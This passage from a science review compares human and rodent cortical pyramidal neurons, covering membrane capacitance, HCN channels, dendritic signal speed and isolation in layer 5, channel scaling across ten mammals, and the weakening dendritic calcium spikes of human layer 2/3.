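| Eyal and colleagues | 2/3 | Nucleated patch | 0.51 (5 cells) | 0.83 (7 mouse cells) |
| Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues | 5 | Nucleated patch | about 0.9 | about 0.9 (rat) |
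| Oláh and colleagues | 2/3 | Nucleated patch | 0.99 (19 cells) | 1.09 (20 rat cells) |
| Oláh and colleagues | 2/3 | Model fit | 0.70 (5 cells) | 1.11 (4 rat cells) |

Model fits have given low human values in both laboratories, but patches from layer 2/3 have given low values in only one. The membrane of human dendrites might differ from the membrane around the soma. A fit would reflect this difference because it covers the whole tree, while a nucleated patch contains only membrane from the soma. This could explain why Oláh and colleagues got different results from the two methods, but not why Eyal and colleagues got low values from patches.

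How the teams corrected for spines may explain part of the gap in the fits. Both multiplied the membrane area of human dendrites more than 60 µm from the soma by 1.9 to include spines. For rodents, Eyal and colleagues also used 1.9 because they had no mouse data, while Oláh and colleagues used 1.5. If Oláh and colleagues had used 1.9 for rats, their rat capacitance would have been roughly 0.9 instead of 1.11, which would have cut the gap between species by about half. Errors in area are a less likely explanation for the low capacitance measured in patches, because the measured diameter would have to be about 40% too large to halve the calculated capacitance.

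The patients may also have differed. The 11 human cells in the 2016 study came from five people who had different medical histories and had taken different drugs. All the cells gave similar values, which is evidence against a single disease or drug as the cause. Still, drugs can affect capacitance. Eyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which the malaria drug mefloquine raised it from 1 to more than 2 µF/cm² in mouse neurons.

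Age is a less likely explanation. Eyal and colleagues compared adults aged 32 to 43 with mice two to three weeks old, and they cite models of monkey neurons that suggest capacitance falls in old age. But the patients in the 2025 study were 49 on average, and membrane patches from their neurons had nearly normal capacitance.

The most useful next experiment would apply both methods to the same cells and measure patches from the dendrites as well as the soma. Chemical analysis could test Eyal and colleagues' proposed explanation, that the human membrane contains an unusual mixture of lipids. They found that human and mouse membranes are about equally thick, and Oláh and colleagues found the same for humans and rats. The larger set of patches makes it unlikely that human layer 2/3 cells in general have half the usual capacitance, though a smaller reduction is possible. In their 2026 review,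 Tore and colleagues still treat the low value as unconfirmed.

Results for the time constant are more consistent. Oláh and colleagues found 11.9 ms in human cells and 12.0 ms in rat cells, and the earlier study also found little difference between species. This fits Mahon's view that the electrical properties of pyramidal neurons vary little among mammals.

### HCN channels and the timing of distant inputs

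HCN channels can speed up synaptic signals without a change in capacitance. Some are open at rest and let positive ions in. When a synaptic input raises the voltage, some of these channels close, and the loss of inward current pulls the voltage back down. The signal therefore ends sooner and overlaps less with the next one.

Kalmbach, Buchin and colleagues (2018), in *h-Channels Contribute to Divergent Intrinsic Membrane Properties of Supragranular Pyramidal Neurons*, compared gene activity in single human and mouse cells from the upper layers of the cortex. The gene for HCN1, one of the proteins that form h-channels, was active throughout the human excitatory neurons but not the mouse ones. They also blocked the channels with the drug ZD7288. According to a later study of layer 5, *Hyperpolarization-Activated Cation Channels Shape the Spiking Frequency Preference*, the drug had much less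 effect on the rodent cells, whose resting voltage hardly changed.

Kalmbach and colleagues simulated a human layer 3 neuron with 1,000 synapses spread along its apical dendrite to find out how HCN channels affect distant inputs. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The channels made synaptic signals at the soma faster, reduced how much they added up over time, and offset some of the delay caused by capacitance. They also let more of the input in the theta range, roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, reach the soma. Theta rhythms are linked to memory.

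HCN channels compensate for the delay of distant inputs but not for their loss of strength. Open channels make the membrane leakier, so a slow signal loses more voltage on the way to the soma. They also shorten the signals, so inputs have to arrive closer together in time to make the cell fire.

The layer 5 findings are harder to interpret. In the study of layer 5, ZD7288 lowered the resting voltage of human cells from −67.5 to −70.8 mV but did not significantly change that of rodent cells, which suggests that HCN channels matter more in humans in this layer too. But Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues measured smaller HCN currents in the far dendrites of human layer 5 cells than in those of rat cells. In human cells, the channels may have a larger effect on the resting voltage at the soma and still be sparser far out on the dendrite.

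### Faster signals in human dendrites

Oláh and colleagues measured signal speed directly, in layer 2/3. They first recorded from pairs of pyramidal neurons in which one cell excited the other. The time from the peak of the first cell's spike to the start of the second cell's response was nearly the same in 17 human pairs (1.11 ms) and 19 rat pairs (1.13 ms). But in the five human and six rat pairs they traced, the shortest path between the two cell bodies was 402 µm in humans and 260 µm in rats. Signals must therefore have travelled faster somewhere along the human path.

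The axon did not explain it, because output spikes travelled along it at about 0.85 m/s in both species. To measure speed in the dendrites, the team placed one pipette on the soma and another on the apical dendrite, on average about 150 µm away. They triggered output spikes at the soma in 62 human and 46 rat cells and timed their arrival at the dendritic pipette. These backpropagating spikes travelled at 0.344 m/s in humans and 0.233 m/s in rats, a difference of 47%. In 24 cells from each species, they also sent a signal shaped like a synaptic input from the dendrite to the soma. It travelled at 0.093 m/s in humans and 0.074 m/s in rats, a difference of 26%. (Shapira and colleagues give these last speeds as 0.9 and 0.7 m/s, which is about ten times too high.)

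Faster conduction in human dendrites is probably not enough to cancel the effect of the longer path. In the traced pairs, the dendritic part of the path was 129 µm long in humans and 85 µm in rats. If human dendrites conducted at the rat speed, the longer dendrites and axons together would add about 0.7 ms to the delay. At the measured human speed, they would add about 0.4 ms, so faster conduction would remove only about half of the extra delay. This estimate is crude, because the speeds come from other cells and vary along a branch. But the paired recordings can't show that compensation is exact either, because with so few pairs they could easily miss a true difference of 0.2 ms.

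The thickness of human dendrites explains only a little of their higher signal speed. Between the two pipettes, human dendrites averaged 2.27 µm in diameter and rat dendrites 2.03 µm, a difference of 12%. Since λ grows with the square root of the diameter, this should make a passive signal only about 6% faster.

Oláh and colleagues also tested whether ion channels were responsible. Blocking HCN channels slowed backpropagating spikes from 0.322 to 0.268 m/s in eight human cells and from 0.163 to 0.149 m/s in nine rat cells, but neither change was statistically significant. These results are not strong evidence against the model of Kalmbach and colleagues, because that model concerned synaptic signals rather than spikes.

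In another experiment, the team blocked sodium channels, calcium channels and NMDA receptors together. Because the cells could no longer fire, they played a recorded spike into the soma. The signal travelled at less than half its usual speed in both species, but it was still faster on average in human dendrites (0.184 m/s, compared with 0.076 m/s). With eight cells from each species, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). The results suggest that these channels speed up spikes in both species but do not account for most of the difference in speed between them.

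The researchers then looked for an explanation by simulating five human and four rat neurons. When they gave every cell the same membrane properties, synaptic signals in the apical dendrite still travelled faster in the human cells (0.08 m/s) than in the rat cells (0.05 m/s), and correcting for thickness did not remove the difference. When they replaced the basal dendrites of every cell with those of one rat neuron, the human speed fell to 0.06 m/s, which was no longer significantly different from the rat speed.

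Basal dendrites can affect signals in the apical dendrite because they draw current away through the soma, and the human basal trees had about 2.6 times as much membrane as the rat ones. Shapira and colleagues explain the effect with a result from cable theory. After a brief input, the voltage at any point is a sum of exponential decays:

V(t) = c₀e^(−t/τ₀) + c₁e^(−t/τ₁) + c₂e^(−t/τ₂) + …

Here τ₀ is the membrane time constant τ, and the coefficients c₀, c₁ and so on depend on where the input arrives and where the voltage is measured. The shorter times τ₁, τ₂ and so on describe how quickly voltage evens out between parts of the cell. A larger tree attached to the soma shortens them, so the signal peaks earlier at the soma even if τ₀ stays the same. If the cell were otherwise identical, the larger tree would also make the signal smaller at the soma.

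It is less certain that the basal dendrites are the main reason signals travel faster in real human neurons. When Oláh and colleagues gave each model the membrane properties fitted to its own recordings, replacing the basal dendrites lowered the average human speed only from 0.085 to 0.08 m/s, compared with about 0.05 m/s in the rats. The difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.2), but nine cells are too few to conclude much from that. The paper is also inconsistent about the cause. Its abstract names the basal tree as the key factor, but a passage in the discussion attributes the shorter delay mainly to the thicker apical trunk.

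Differences in age or brain region could also explain some of the measured difference. The rats were 19 to 46 days old and the recordings came from their touch cortex, while most of the human tissue came from the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes of adults.

### What holds in each layer

Recordings from layer 2/3 neurons support the view that signals travel faster near the soma in human dendrites than in rodent ones, though the cause is unsettled. There is also good evidence that HCN channels have more influence in these neurons in humans than in rodents, since Kalmbach and colleagues and Oláh and colleagues both found that blocking the channels changed the resting voltage only in human cells. The evidence for how these channels affect distant inputs still comes mainly from a simulation.

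Neither mechanism makes signals from the far tuft reach the soma as quickly as they do in a rat. In the simulations with identical membranes, the longest delay from dendrite to soma was 25 ms in human cells and 13 ms in rat cells. The case for compensation is even weaker in layer 5, where capacitance was normal and synaptic signals faded over the same distance as in rats. Because the dendrites of these human cells are much longer, their far ends should be more isolated from the soma.

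## Recordings from layer 5: longer dendrites, more isolated from the cell body

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues measured how much voltage a distant signal loses along the long dendrites of human layer 5 cells, and whether dendritic spikes make up for the loss. In both species, they looked for the cells with the largest somas and thickest apical dendrites in the layer. Their most distant human recording site was 1,834 µm from the soma.

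### How much voltage reaches the soma

With two pipettes on each neuron, the team measured how much of a steady voltage change at one pipette reached the other. They used negative current, which keeps the channels that produce spikes closed. For signals travelling towards the soma, the voltage fell by half over 453 µm in rats (95% confidence interval 406–531 µm) and 456 µm in humans (384–536 µm). These intervals are wide enough that there could still be a modest difference between the species.

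If the loss is exponential, the fraction of the voltage left after a distance x is

fraction left = 2^(−x/h)

where h is the distance over which the voltage halves. After 550 µm, roughly the distance from a rat's soma to the main fork of its apical dendrite, about 43% is left. After 1,500 µm, far out on a human apical dendrite, about 10% is left. The team fitted a somewhat different curve to its data, so these percentages are only illustrations.

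By contrast, signals travelling outwards from the soma fell by half over 277 µm in rats and 533 µm in humans, so they spread almost twice as far in the human cells.

| Layer 5 measurement | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Distance over which voltage halves, towards the soma | 453 µm (17 recordings, 9 rats) | 456 µm (16 recordings, 4 patients) |
| Distance over which voltage halves, away from the soma | 277 µm (19 recordings, 10 rats) | 533 µm (15 recordings, 3 patients) |
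| Median input resistance of the far dendrite | 15.7 MΩ (72 recordings, 19 rats) | 35.1 MΩ (26 recordings, 7 patients) |
| Median HCN current in a patch of far dendrite | 13.1 pA (56 patches, 8 rats) | 4.6 pA (34 patches, 2 patients) |

("Far" means more than 400 µm from the soma in rats and more than 900 µm in humans. MΩ stands for megaohms and pA for picoamps.)

Signals weaken by different amounts in the two directions because the soma and the far dendrite differ in input resistance, the voltage change at a site per unit of current injected there. In a passive cell, current injected at site A changes the voltage at site B by as much as the same current injected at B changes the voltage at A. If R_AB is this shared voltage change per unit of current, and R_AA is the input resistance at A, then the fraction of a signal at A that reaches B is R_AB/R_AA. The signal therefore loses more when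 it starts from the end with the higher input resistance. That end is the soma in rats but the far dendrite in humans, so human signals lose more traveling from the dendrite to the soma, which is the direction that matters for the cell's output.

But the higher resistance also helps distant inputs, because the same synaptic current produces more than twice as much local voltage in a distant human dendrite as in a distant rat one. Multiplying the median resistances by the fractions above gives about 6.8 mV at the rat soma and 3.6 mV at the human soma for each nanoamp of steady current. By this rough estimate, a distant human input is about half as effective as a distant rat one, although the fraction of its voltage that reaches the soma is only a quarter as large. The estimate is rough because the median resistances come from dendrites at many different distances. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues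 saw no sign that human dendrites compensate for their length. This is true of the voltage loss per micrometre, but slightly overstated for the effect of a given current.

### Weak dendritic spikes and rare bursts

The team injected current into a human neuron's dendrite 1,256 µm from the soma, at a site comparable to the main fork of a rat's apical dendrite. The dendrite spiked, as it does in rats, but the spikes died out on the way to the soma instead of setting off a burst.

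The team then compared the spikes produced by the smallest current that could trigger one at each recording site, using 57 recordings from 21 rats and 34 from seven patients. Far from the soma, human spikes were shorter and had a smaller area under the voltage curve, so they supplied less of the sustained voltage that drives a burst. Dendrites far from the soma needed about the same current to spike in both species. Because the human dendrites had higher input resistance, that current should have raised their voltage more, which suggests that they need a larger voltage change to start a spike.

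Recordings from the soma also showed its weak link to the dendrite, which helps to produce bursts, or rapid groups of spikes. Most of the rat cells (70 recordings from 18 rats) fired a burst at rheobase, the smallest steady current that made them fire at all. Few of the human cells did (39 recordings from six patients). The human cells also needed more current to fire, but they could fire repeatedly, and their highest steady firing rate was not significantly different from that of the rat cells.

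The shape of the output spikes supports this. During a rat burst, the later spikes were smaller and rose more slowly, as happens when a long dendritic current keeps the voltage at the soma raised. The human spikes did not show this pattern.

### Making rat neurons behave like human ones

These differences could mean that human dendrites have different ion channels, or similar channels but a weaker link to the soma. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues tested the second possibility by breaking the link in rat neurons.

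In six recordings from five rats, one pipette held the voltage at the soma fixed while another injected current into the dendrite. This stopped the soma from firing. The far dendrite still spiked, because a pipette at the soma has little control over the voltage so far away, but its spikes became much narrower. Their width, area and speed of rise no longer differed significantly from those of human dendritic spikes.

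Much of the duration of a rat's dendritic spike therefore depends on the soma. The dendritic spike triggers output spikes, which travel back into the dendrite and prolong it. In the human cells, the dendritic spike usually failed to trigger an output spike, so nothing came back to prolong it.

In the converse experiment, the team held the dendrite's voltage fixed at sites an average of 378 µm from the soma. This abolished bursts but hardly changed the first output spike (mean height 95.6 mV, compared with 99.8 mV before). Weaker coupling is thus enough to produce both the narrow dendritic spikes and the lack of bursts.

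With six recordings, a test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the spikes match. Fixing the voltage at the soma is also a more drastic change than lengthening a dendrite, because it removes output spikes altogether. Weaker coupling can account for the behaviour of the human neurons, but the experiments don't rule out a change in the channels as well, and the team's simulations suggest there is one.

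### Stretched or scaled?

A longer dendrite could have the same number of channels spread over more membrane, or more channels at the same density. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues simulated both. They began with a simplified model of a rat neuron, with a 500 µm apical trunk that split twice to form a small tuft. They then made the apical dendrite 2.5 times as long.

In the stretched version, the total number of channels stayed the same, so their density fell to 40% of the original. A dendritic spike that started at the fork, now 1,250 µm from the soma, did not make the soma fire. Current injected at the soma produced separate output spikes without activating the far dendrite. Both results resembled the human recordings.

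In the "scaled" version, the channel density stayed the same, so the dendrite had 2.5 times as many channels. Dendritic spikes did trigger output spikes in this version, and output spikes did engage the dendrite, even though the distance was just as long. Each stretch of membrane adds current that sets off the next, so a spike can travel far unless the channels are too sparse. In the model, then, length isolates the far dendrite only when the channels are also sparser.

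The team tested this by pulling small patches of membrane from distant dendrites and lowering the voltage across them to open the HCN channels. They used pipettes of matched size to keep the patches comparable. The median current in human patches was 35% of that in rat patches, close to the 40% that the stretched model implies. Three quarters of the human patches gave 8.0 pA or less, and three quarters of the rat patches gave 8.9 pA or more. But all the human patches came from two patients. The experiment also measured only HCN channels, so the lower density of sodium and calcium channels, which produce the spikes, remained an assumption of the model.

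HCN channels open in response to negative current and pull the voltage partway back, an effect called sag. Sag was similar in the far dendrites of both species, although the human ones had smaller HCN currents. Sparser channels would explain this too, because sag depends on the strength of the HCN current relative to the other currents across the membrane. If all the channels are sparser by the same factor, sag stays the same but input resistance is higher, as was found in the human dendrites.

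Cable theory allows a further rough check. If the channels open at rest are 2.5 times as sparse in human dendrites, the membrane resistance is 2.5 times as high, and the length constant should be about 1.6 times as long. In the recordings, averaging the voltage loss per micrometre in the two directions cancels the effect of unequal input resistance at the two ends. On that average, voltage halves over about 340 µm in rats and 490 µm in humans, a ratio of 1.4. This longer spread offsets only part of a 2.5-fold increase in dendrite length.

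Recordings from mice also suggest that length alone doesn't weaken the link between dendrite and cell body. *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* compared layer 5 cells in two visual areas of the mouse cortex. The cells with shorter apical dendrites had less excitable dendrites and fired fewer bursts, the reverse of the contrast between humans and rats. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* contrasts the two findings but doesn't reconcile them. They are compatible if the longer mouse dendrites keep their channel density, as in the scaled model, while human dendrites do not. Some extra length may also help a dendrite spike, while much more isolates it. The mouse dendrites are all far shorter than the human ones, so they can't show what happens at human length.

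### Ten mammals and one exception

Comparing two species cannot show whether sparse channels are unique to humans or normal for any animal with large neurons. The same laboratory therefore recorded from layer 5 pyramidal neurons in ten mammals, including macaques and marmosets (Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues, 2021, *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics*). According to *Beyond scaling*, an article on how brains change with size, the species ranged from the Etruscan shrew to humans, and their brain sizes varied 14,000-fold.

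In nine of the ten species, larger neurons had *more* channel conductance per unit of membrane. (Conductance is the ease with which current passes through the open channels.) The increase matched what geometry requires to keep conductance per unit of brain volume constant. A cylinder of diameter d has 4/d units of surface for each unit of volume, so if g is the conductance per unit of membrane,

conductance per unit of volume = g · 4/d

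When d doubles, g must also double to keep the result the same. This rule held for HCN channels and for voltage-gated potassium channels, which open as the voltage rises and help to end spikes. In human neurons, both conductances were much lower than the rule predicts.

This changes the meaning of the earlier comparison with rats. In the other mammals, channel density rises with neuron size, so human neurons are an exception. They are not the far end of a trend in which neurons spread a fixed number of channels over more membrane as they grow. Nine of the ten species, all but humans, fit a version of Mahon's view that neurons vary little across mammals, in which their properties change predictably with size.

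In *A Striking Difference Between Neurons of Humans and Other Mammals*, MIT's announcement of the study, Trafton reports that the team proposes an energy-saving explanation for the sparser channels. Neurons spend energy pumping out the ions that their channels let in, so having fewer channels may save energy that the brain can use elsewhere. The recordings do not test this idea. Even if it is right, the isolation of the far dendrites could be a side effect of saving energy rather than something evolution favoured for its own sake.

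Humans were also the only species in the study whose tissue came from neurosurgical patients, so illness, drugs or surgical anaesthesia could have caused the one exception. In 2018, Kalmbach and colleagues, who also used surgical tissue, found that HCN channels had more influence in human layer 2/3 cells than in mouse ones. This is some evidence against a general loss of these channels through disease, but disease could affect the two layers differently. Macaque tissue prepared after the same drugs and anaesthesia would be a useful control.

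### Strong dendritic spikes in a rare cell type

In 2021, a team led by Brian Kalmbach and Jonathan Ting at the Allen Institute in Seattle found clear dendritic spikes in human layer 5. They concentrated on extratelencephalic (ET) neurons, large cells whose axons leave the forebrain. Most of the rodent work had used broadly the same type of cell. The other main class in the layer, intratelencephalic (IT) neurons, sends its axons only within the forebrain.

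The researchers identified ET cells by their genes, because a slice of surgical tissue doesn't show where an axon once led. They used Patch-seq, a method in which the recording pipette also collects the cell's RNA, and matched the active genes with those of known mouse types. The accompanying data release, the Allen Institute's *Multimodal Analysis of Human Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, includes electrical recordings from 113 human cells. The team sequenced RNA from 25 of them and traced the dendrites of 15. The cells fell into two broad classes that resembled ET and IT neurons, and human ET cells shared many properties with rodent ones. Differences between the species were often smaller than those between the two classes within one species.

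Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues had recorded dendritic spikes in human layer 5 neurons three years before the study, but the spikes were weak and often failed to reach the soma. The Allen Institute's news article about the study, *These rare human neurons generate electrical signals in two different cellular parts*, overstates the conflict by reporting that other researchers had not found such spikes in living human neurons. The studies disagree about how strong the spikes are and how much influence they have.

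Cell type is a possible explanation, because ET cells are much rarer in humans than in mice. Their share in humans is about 5%, so if Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues had picked cells at random, only about two of the 39 human recordings from the soma would have come from ET cells.

The researchers looked for big somas and thick dendrites because these are marks of the large cells known from rodents, but the same search can produce different mixtures of cell types in humans and rats. Suppose the search makes an ET cell 20 times as likely to be chosen as an IT cell. If 25% of the cells in the layer are ET, as in mice, then 87% of the chosen cells will be ET. If only 5% are ET, as in humans, then 51% will be. The factor of 20 is invented and the rat share may differ from that of mice, but the example shows how a comparison of "large layer 5 cells" can become partly a comparison of different cell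 types. Moradi Chameh and colleagues add that the share of ET cells varies from patient to patient, which matters when the recordings come from only a few people.

Cell type probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Three quarters of the distant human dendrites had an input resistance of at least 29.8 MΩ, while three quarters of the rat ones had 19.5 MΩ or less. If half the human cells had been ET neurons with dendrites just like those of rats, the lower part of the human range should have overlapped with the rat range. The HCN currents show a similar gap. Either very few of the human cells were ET neurons, despite the deliberate search for large cells, or human ET neurons also have sparser HCN channels than those of rats.

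Brain region is a less likely explanation, because both teams sampled the temporal lobe, including the middle temporal gyrus. The recording site's distance from the soma could matter more, because a dendritic spike is more likely to reach the soma if it starts nearby. The best test would combine the two methods by recording from the soma and the far dendrite of the same human neuron, at known distances, and then sequencing its RNA to establish its type. If confirmed ET cells produced wide dendritic spikes and bursts even from beyond 1,200 µm, the isolation found in 2018 would apply mainly to other layer 5 cells. Those cells make up at least nine tenths of the excitatory cells in human layer 5, so the isolation would still matter for estimates of how much a typical neuron computes.

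### Separate processing or wasted input?

Isolation also protects the inputs on a branch from interference, which is why the review *Dendrites and Efficiency* treats dendritic compartments as semi-independent units. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* suggests that the isolated upper part of a human layer 5 cell may be one such unit. It could combine feedback from other brain regions before the feedback meets the sensory input lower down.

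But a unit has to affect something. A simple way to write the cell's output is

output = 1 if w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ > threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here each f is the result of one unit's operation on its inputs, and each w is the strength of that unit's connection to the soma. If the units are not isolated at all, they merge and no longer perform separate operations. If a unit's w is zero, its operation has no effect on the output. Isolation therefore adds to what the cell computes only up to a point, and the slice recordings don't establish whether human dendrites are past that point.

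Suppose an event raises the voltage on the apical dendrite by 45 mV for long enough to approach a steady state. In a rat neuron, 43% of that change would reach the soma, or about 19 mV, which might be enough to make a resting cell fire. Only 10%, or about 4.5 mV, would reach the soma of a human neuron. That can't make a resting cell fire, but it can be enough when other inputs have already brought the cell close to threshold. A distant input to a human neuron could therefore adjust the response to inputs near the soma but couldn't trigger one by itself. Events in the thin outer branches would have even less effect, because more of the voltage would be lost before it reached the main dendrite.

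A local spike might also be useful without immediately affecting the cell's firing, because calcium that enters during the spike can change the strength of nearby synapses. Cichon and Gan (2015), cited by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues, found that branch-specific calcium spikes cause lasting changes of this kind. Synapses on a human dendrite could therefore change to reflect which inputs occur together, even when the soma does not fire. Those changes would still have to influence the soma later to affect behaviour.

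Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues point out that it would be odd for a cell to use so much energy on distant synapses for no purpose. This is a reasonable argument against total isolation, since evolution would probably have removed such a structure if it did nothing. It doesn't show that the structure adds a separate unit of computation, because the synapses could also serve a purpose by influencing the soma weakly. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues leave open whether the isolation is a defect that the living brain corrects or a feature that increases computing power.

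### Dendrites in living animals

Recordings from awake mice show how much of this independence the rodent brain uses. Two groups made layer 5 neurons in the primary visual cortex produce a protein that glows when it binds calcium, then watched the soma and apical dendrite of the same cells under a two-photon microscope.

Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza, Brown and Harnett (2019), in *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, found that activity in the upper apical trunk closely followed activity at the soma. The correlation stayed high whether or not the mouse was running or looking at a visual stimulus. Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, also imaged the tuft, where calcium signals were usually widespread and closely linked to those in the trunk and soma. Signals became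 less frequent with distance from the soma, so some activity at the soma did not reach the tuft.

These results count against the idea that the apical dendrite of a mouse usually works as a separate processor. They do not show whether dendritic spikes trigger bursts or bursts travel back and trigger dendritic spikes, because calcium signals are too slow to show which came first. Calcium imaging also misses voltage changes too small to open calcium channels and can miss brief events confined to one thin branch, so some independent processing could go undetected.

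The same close coupling may not hold in humans, because the slice experiments found that output spikes engage human dendrites less. If that difference persists in the living brain, activity in human dendrites should follow the soma less closely. The correlation could be lower because the dendrite is active on its own more often, which would fit the idea of a separate unit, or because it is silent while the soma fires. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to count how often the dendrite is active when the soma is not.

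Coupling also depends on the state of the brain. According to the Allen Institute, researchers have linked dendritic signals in mice to conscious perception and found that general anaesthesia cuts these signals off from the rest of the neuron. Anaesthesia does not change the dendrite's length, so something else must control the coupling. If human neurons can also strengthen their coupling, their dendrites would look more isolated in a slice, which lacks the chemical signals of an awake brain, than they are in an awake person. Variable coupling could be more useful than coupling that is always strong, because the cell could process distant inputs separately and let them influence its output only at certain times.

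In other pyramidal neurons, dendrites may be less tightly coupled to the cell body than they are in the mouse visual cortex. Noguchi and colleagues reported independent dendritic activity in the CA3 region of the hippocampus in *Science* in 2026, which is evidence against close coupling being a rule for all pyramidal neurons. But CA3 cells differ from layer 5 cells in shape and inputs, so the finding does not show how independent the long apical dendrites of the human cortex are.

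## Recordings from layer 2/3: a calcium spike that weakens as input grows

In human layer 5, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found dendritic spikes that were weak and usually died out before reaching the soma. In layer 2/3, Gidon and colleagues found dendrites that fire readily on their own, and a calcium spike that gets smaller as its input gets stronger. They recorded from 52 dendrites in tissue from 27 patients with epilepsy and three with brain tumours, placing one pipette on the soma and another on the apical dendrite.

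Steady voltage changes fade over a short distance in these dendrites, with a length constant of 195 µm from dendrite to soma (23 recordings). The somas were about 850 µm below the surface on average, so if the loss stays exponential all the way, only about 1% of a steady voltage change near the surface would reach the soma. Signals travelling outwards spread further, with a length constant of 475 µm (34 recordings), but output spikes still faded on their way to the tuft. When the team made the soma fire ten times at 50 spikes per second, two-photon imaging showed no calcium entering the far dendrite. Ten spikes at 200 per second reached most of the apical dendrite, though the signal was much weaker in the tuft.

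### Spikes that begin in the dendrite

The team then injected positive current into the dendrite. When the pipette was close to the soma (170 µm away on average), the soma fired first and its spike travelled back into the dendrite. When the pipette was further out (323 µm on average), the dendrite fired first, and in many cells the soma did not fire.

To find out which channels carried these spikes, the team applied two channel blockers. The spikes persisted in four cells treated with tetrodotoxin (TTX), which blocks sodium channels. In one cell, they also replaced the sodium in the surrounding fluid with a larger ion, in case some sodium channels were resistant to TTX, and the dendrite still spiked. Cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, abolished the spikes in all five cells tested. The spikes returned in the three cells recorded long enough to wash the cadmium out. Because the spikes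 need calcium channels, Gidon and colleagues named them dendritic calcium action potentials, or dCaAPs.

The four cells from tumour patients are evidence that the spike also occurs outside the temporal lobe, but weaker evidence than the team suggests. Of the three tumours in its table of patients, two are on the inner side of the temporal lobe and only one is in the frontal lobe. The table lists no epilepsy drugs for these patients, which makes it less likely that such drugs cause the spike.

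The team found dCaAPs in 39 cells. At threshold, the spikes had a mean height of 43.8 mV (range 13 to 67 mV). They lasted an average of 4.4 ms, measured at half their height, which is brief for a calcium spike. A dCaAP rises gradually, while an output spike arriving from the soma begins with a sharp kink, so the two are easy to tell apart. The height of a dCaAP did not depend on how far the pipette was from the soma, possibly because the spikes start at different places in different cells.

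In 27 of the 39 cells, a steady current set off a train of dCaAPs, at an average of 4.6 per second. The other 12 cells fired only one, at the start of the current.

In 17 of 37 cells, dCaAPs triggered output spikes, but never more than one each, unlike the bursts that follow a calcium spike in rat layer 5. In 11 of those 17 cells, the output spike could come long after the dCaAP had ended, with an average delay of 54 ms. Gidon and colleagues do not explain this delay. In the other 20 cells, dCaAPs stayed in the dendrite and the soma did not fire. The pipettes in these cells were further from the soma (335 µm, compared with 265 µm), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

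The team also timed some output spikes so that they travelled back into the dendrite during a dCaAP. The combined voltage was roughly the sum of the two, without the extra amplification seen in rat layer 5.

### Largest at threshold

Ordinary output spikes are all-or-none. Once the voltage passes the threshold, open channels cause more channels to open, so stronger input makes the spikes more frequent but hardly any taller. NMDA spikes and the calcium spikes of rodent layer 5 get larger as the input grows, while dCaAPs get smaller.

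Gidon and colleagues measured this in 12 dendrites whose dCaAPs did not trigger output spikes. They raised the injected current step by step and measured the first dCaAP at each level. It was tallest at rheobase, here the smallest current that triggers a dCaAP, and shrank roughly exponentially as the current increased:

A(I) = A₀ · e^(−(I/I₀ − 1)/0.39)

I is the injected current, I₀ the rheobase, and A₀ the height of the spike at rheobase. The constant 0.39 is the average for the 12 dendrites. With this constant, a spike that is 44 mV tall at rheobase would shrink to 26 mV at 1.2 times the rheobase, 12 mV at 1.5 times and about 3 mV at twice. When the team fitted the same kind of curve to output spikes at the soma, the constant was 82, so doubling the current would lower those spikes by only about 1%. The dendrites differed in their rheobase and in how quickly their spikes shrank.

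A smaller spike could still deliver as much current to the soma if it lasted longer. dCaAPs did get wider as the input current increased, but their height multiplied by their width still fell. Another experiment replaced the steady current with a brief pulse that imitated a volley of synaptic input, with a rise time constant of 20 ms and a decay time constant of 80 ms. As the pulse got stronger, the dCaAP again got smaller and the soma stopped firing.

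There is less evidence that the weakening changes the neuron's output. Twelve cells produced trains of dCaAPs that could trigger output spikes, and in four of these the soma fired less as the current into the dendrite increased. One of the four fired at 260 and 275 picoamps but not at weaker or stronger currents. When the team injected current into the soma of the same cells, their firing increased with the current as usual, so the somas were still working.

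The team measured the decay constant in a different set of 12 cells. The figure of 0.39 describes dendrites whose spikes were too weak at the soma to make it fire, while the evidence for reduced output comes from four other cells. All the human recordings used current from a pipette, so it is unclear how often natural input would fall within the narrow range that produces a large dCaAP.

### What could make the spike shrink?

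In the supplement to their paper, Gidon and colleagues propose a mechanism based on known ion channels. They simulated a short piece of dendrite with calcium channels that open at high voltage, BK channels, a constant leak, and a pump that removes calcium. BK channels let potassium out of the cell, and they open more readily when the voltage is high and calcium has built up inside.

A current that raises the voltage far enough opens the calcium channels. Calcium flows in and raises the voltage further, which produces the spike. The high voltage and the calcium then open the BK channels, which let potassium out of the cell and end the spike. A stronger current keeps the voltage higher, so more BK channels can be open when the next spike begins. Their outward current cancels more of the inward calcium current, which makes that spike smaller.

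The model reproduced the height, width, slow rise and weakening of real dCaAPs. The team changed only the speed at which the BK channels open and close, and took the other channel descriptions from earlier studies. The model could not reproduce the weakening unless the BK channels responded to both voltage and calcium. Slowing the pump's removal of calcium made the spikes shrink more steeply as the current increased, and speeding it up made them shrink less.

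But the first spike in each simulated train was too tall, and the team left out the further mechanism that would have reduced it. This gap is significant because the decay constant of 0.39 comes from the *first* dCaAP in each recording, when the cell has had little time to build up calcium and the proposed mechanism should be weakest. The model therefore explains the later spikes in a train better than it explains the measurement it was meant to account for.

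The team also did not test the idea on human cells. If BK channels are responsible, a drug that blocks them should lengthen dCaAPs and reduce or abolish their weakening as input grows.

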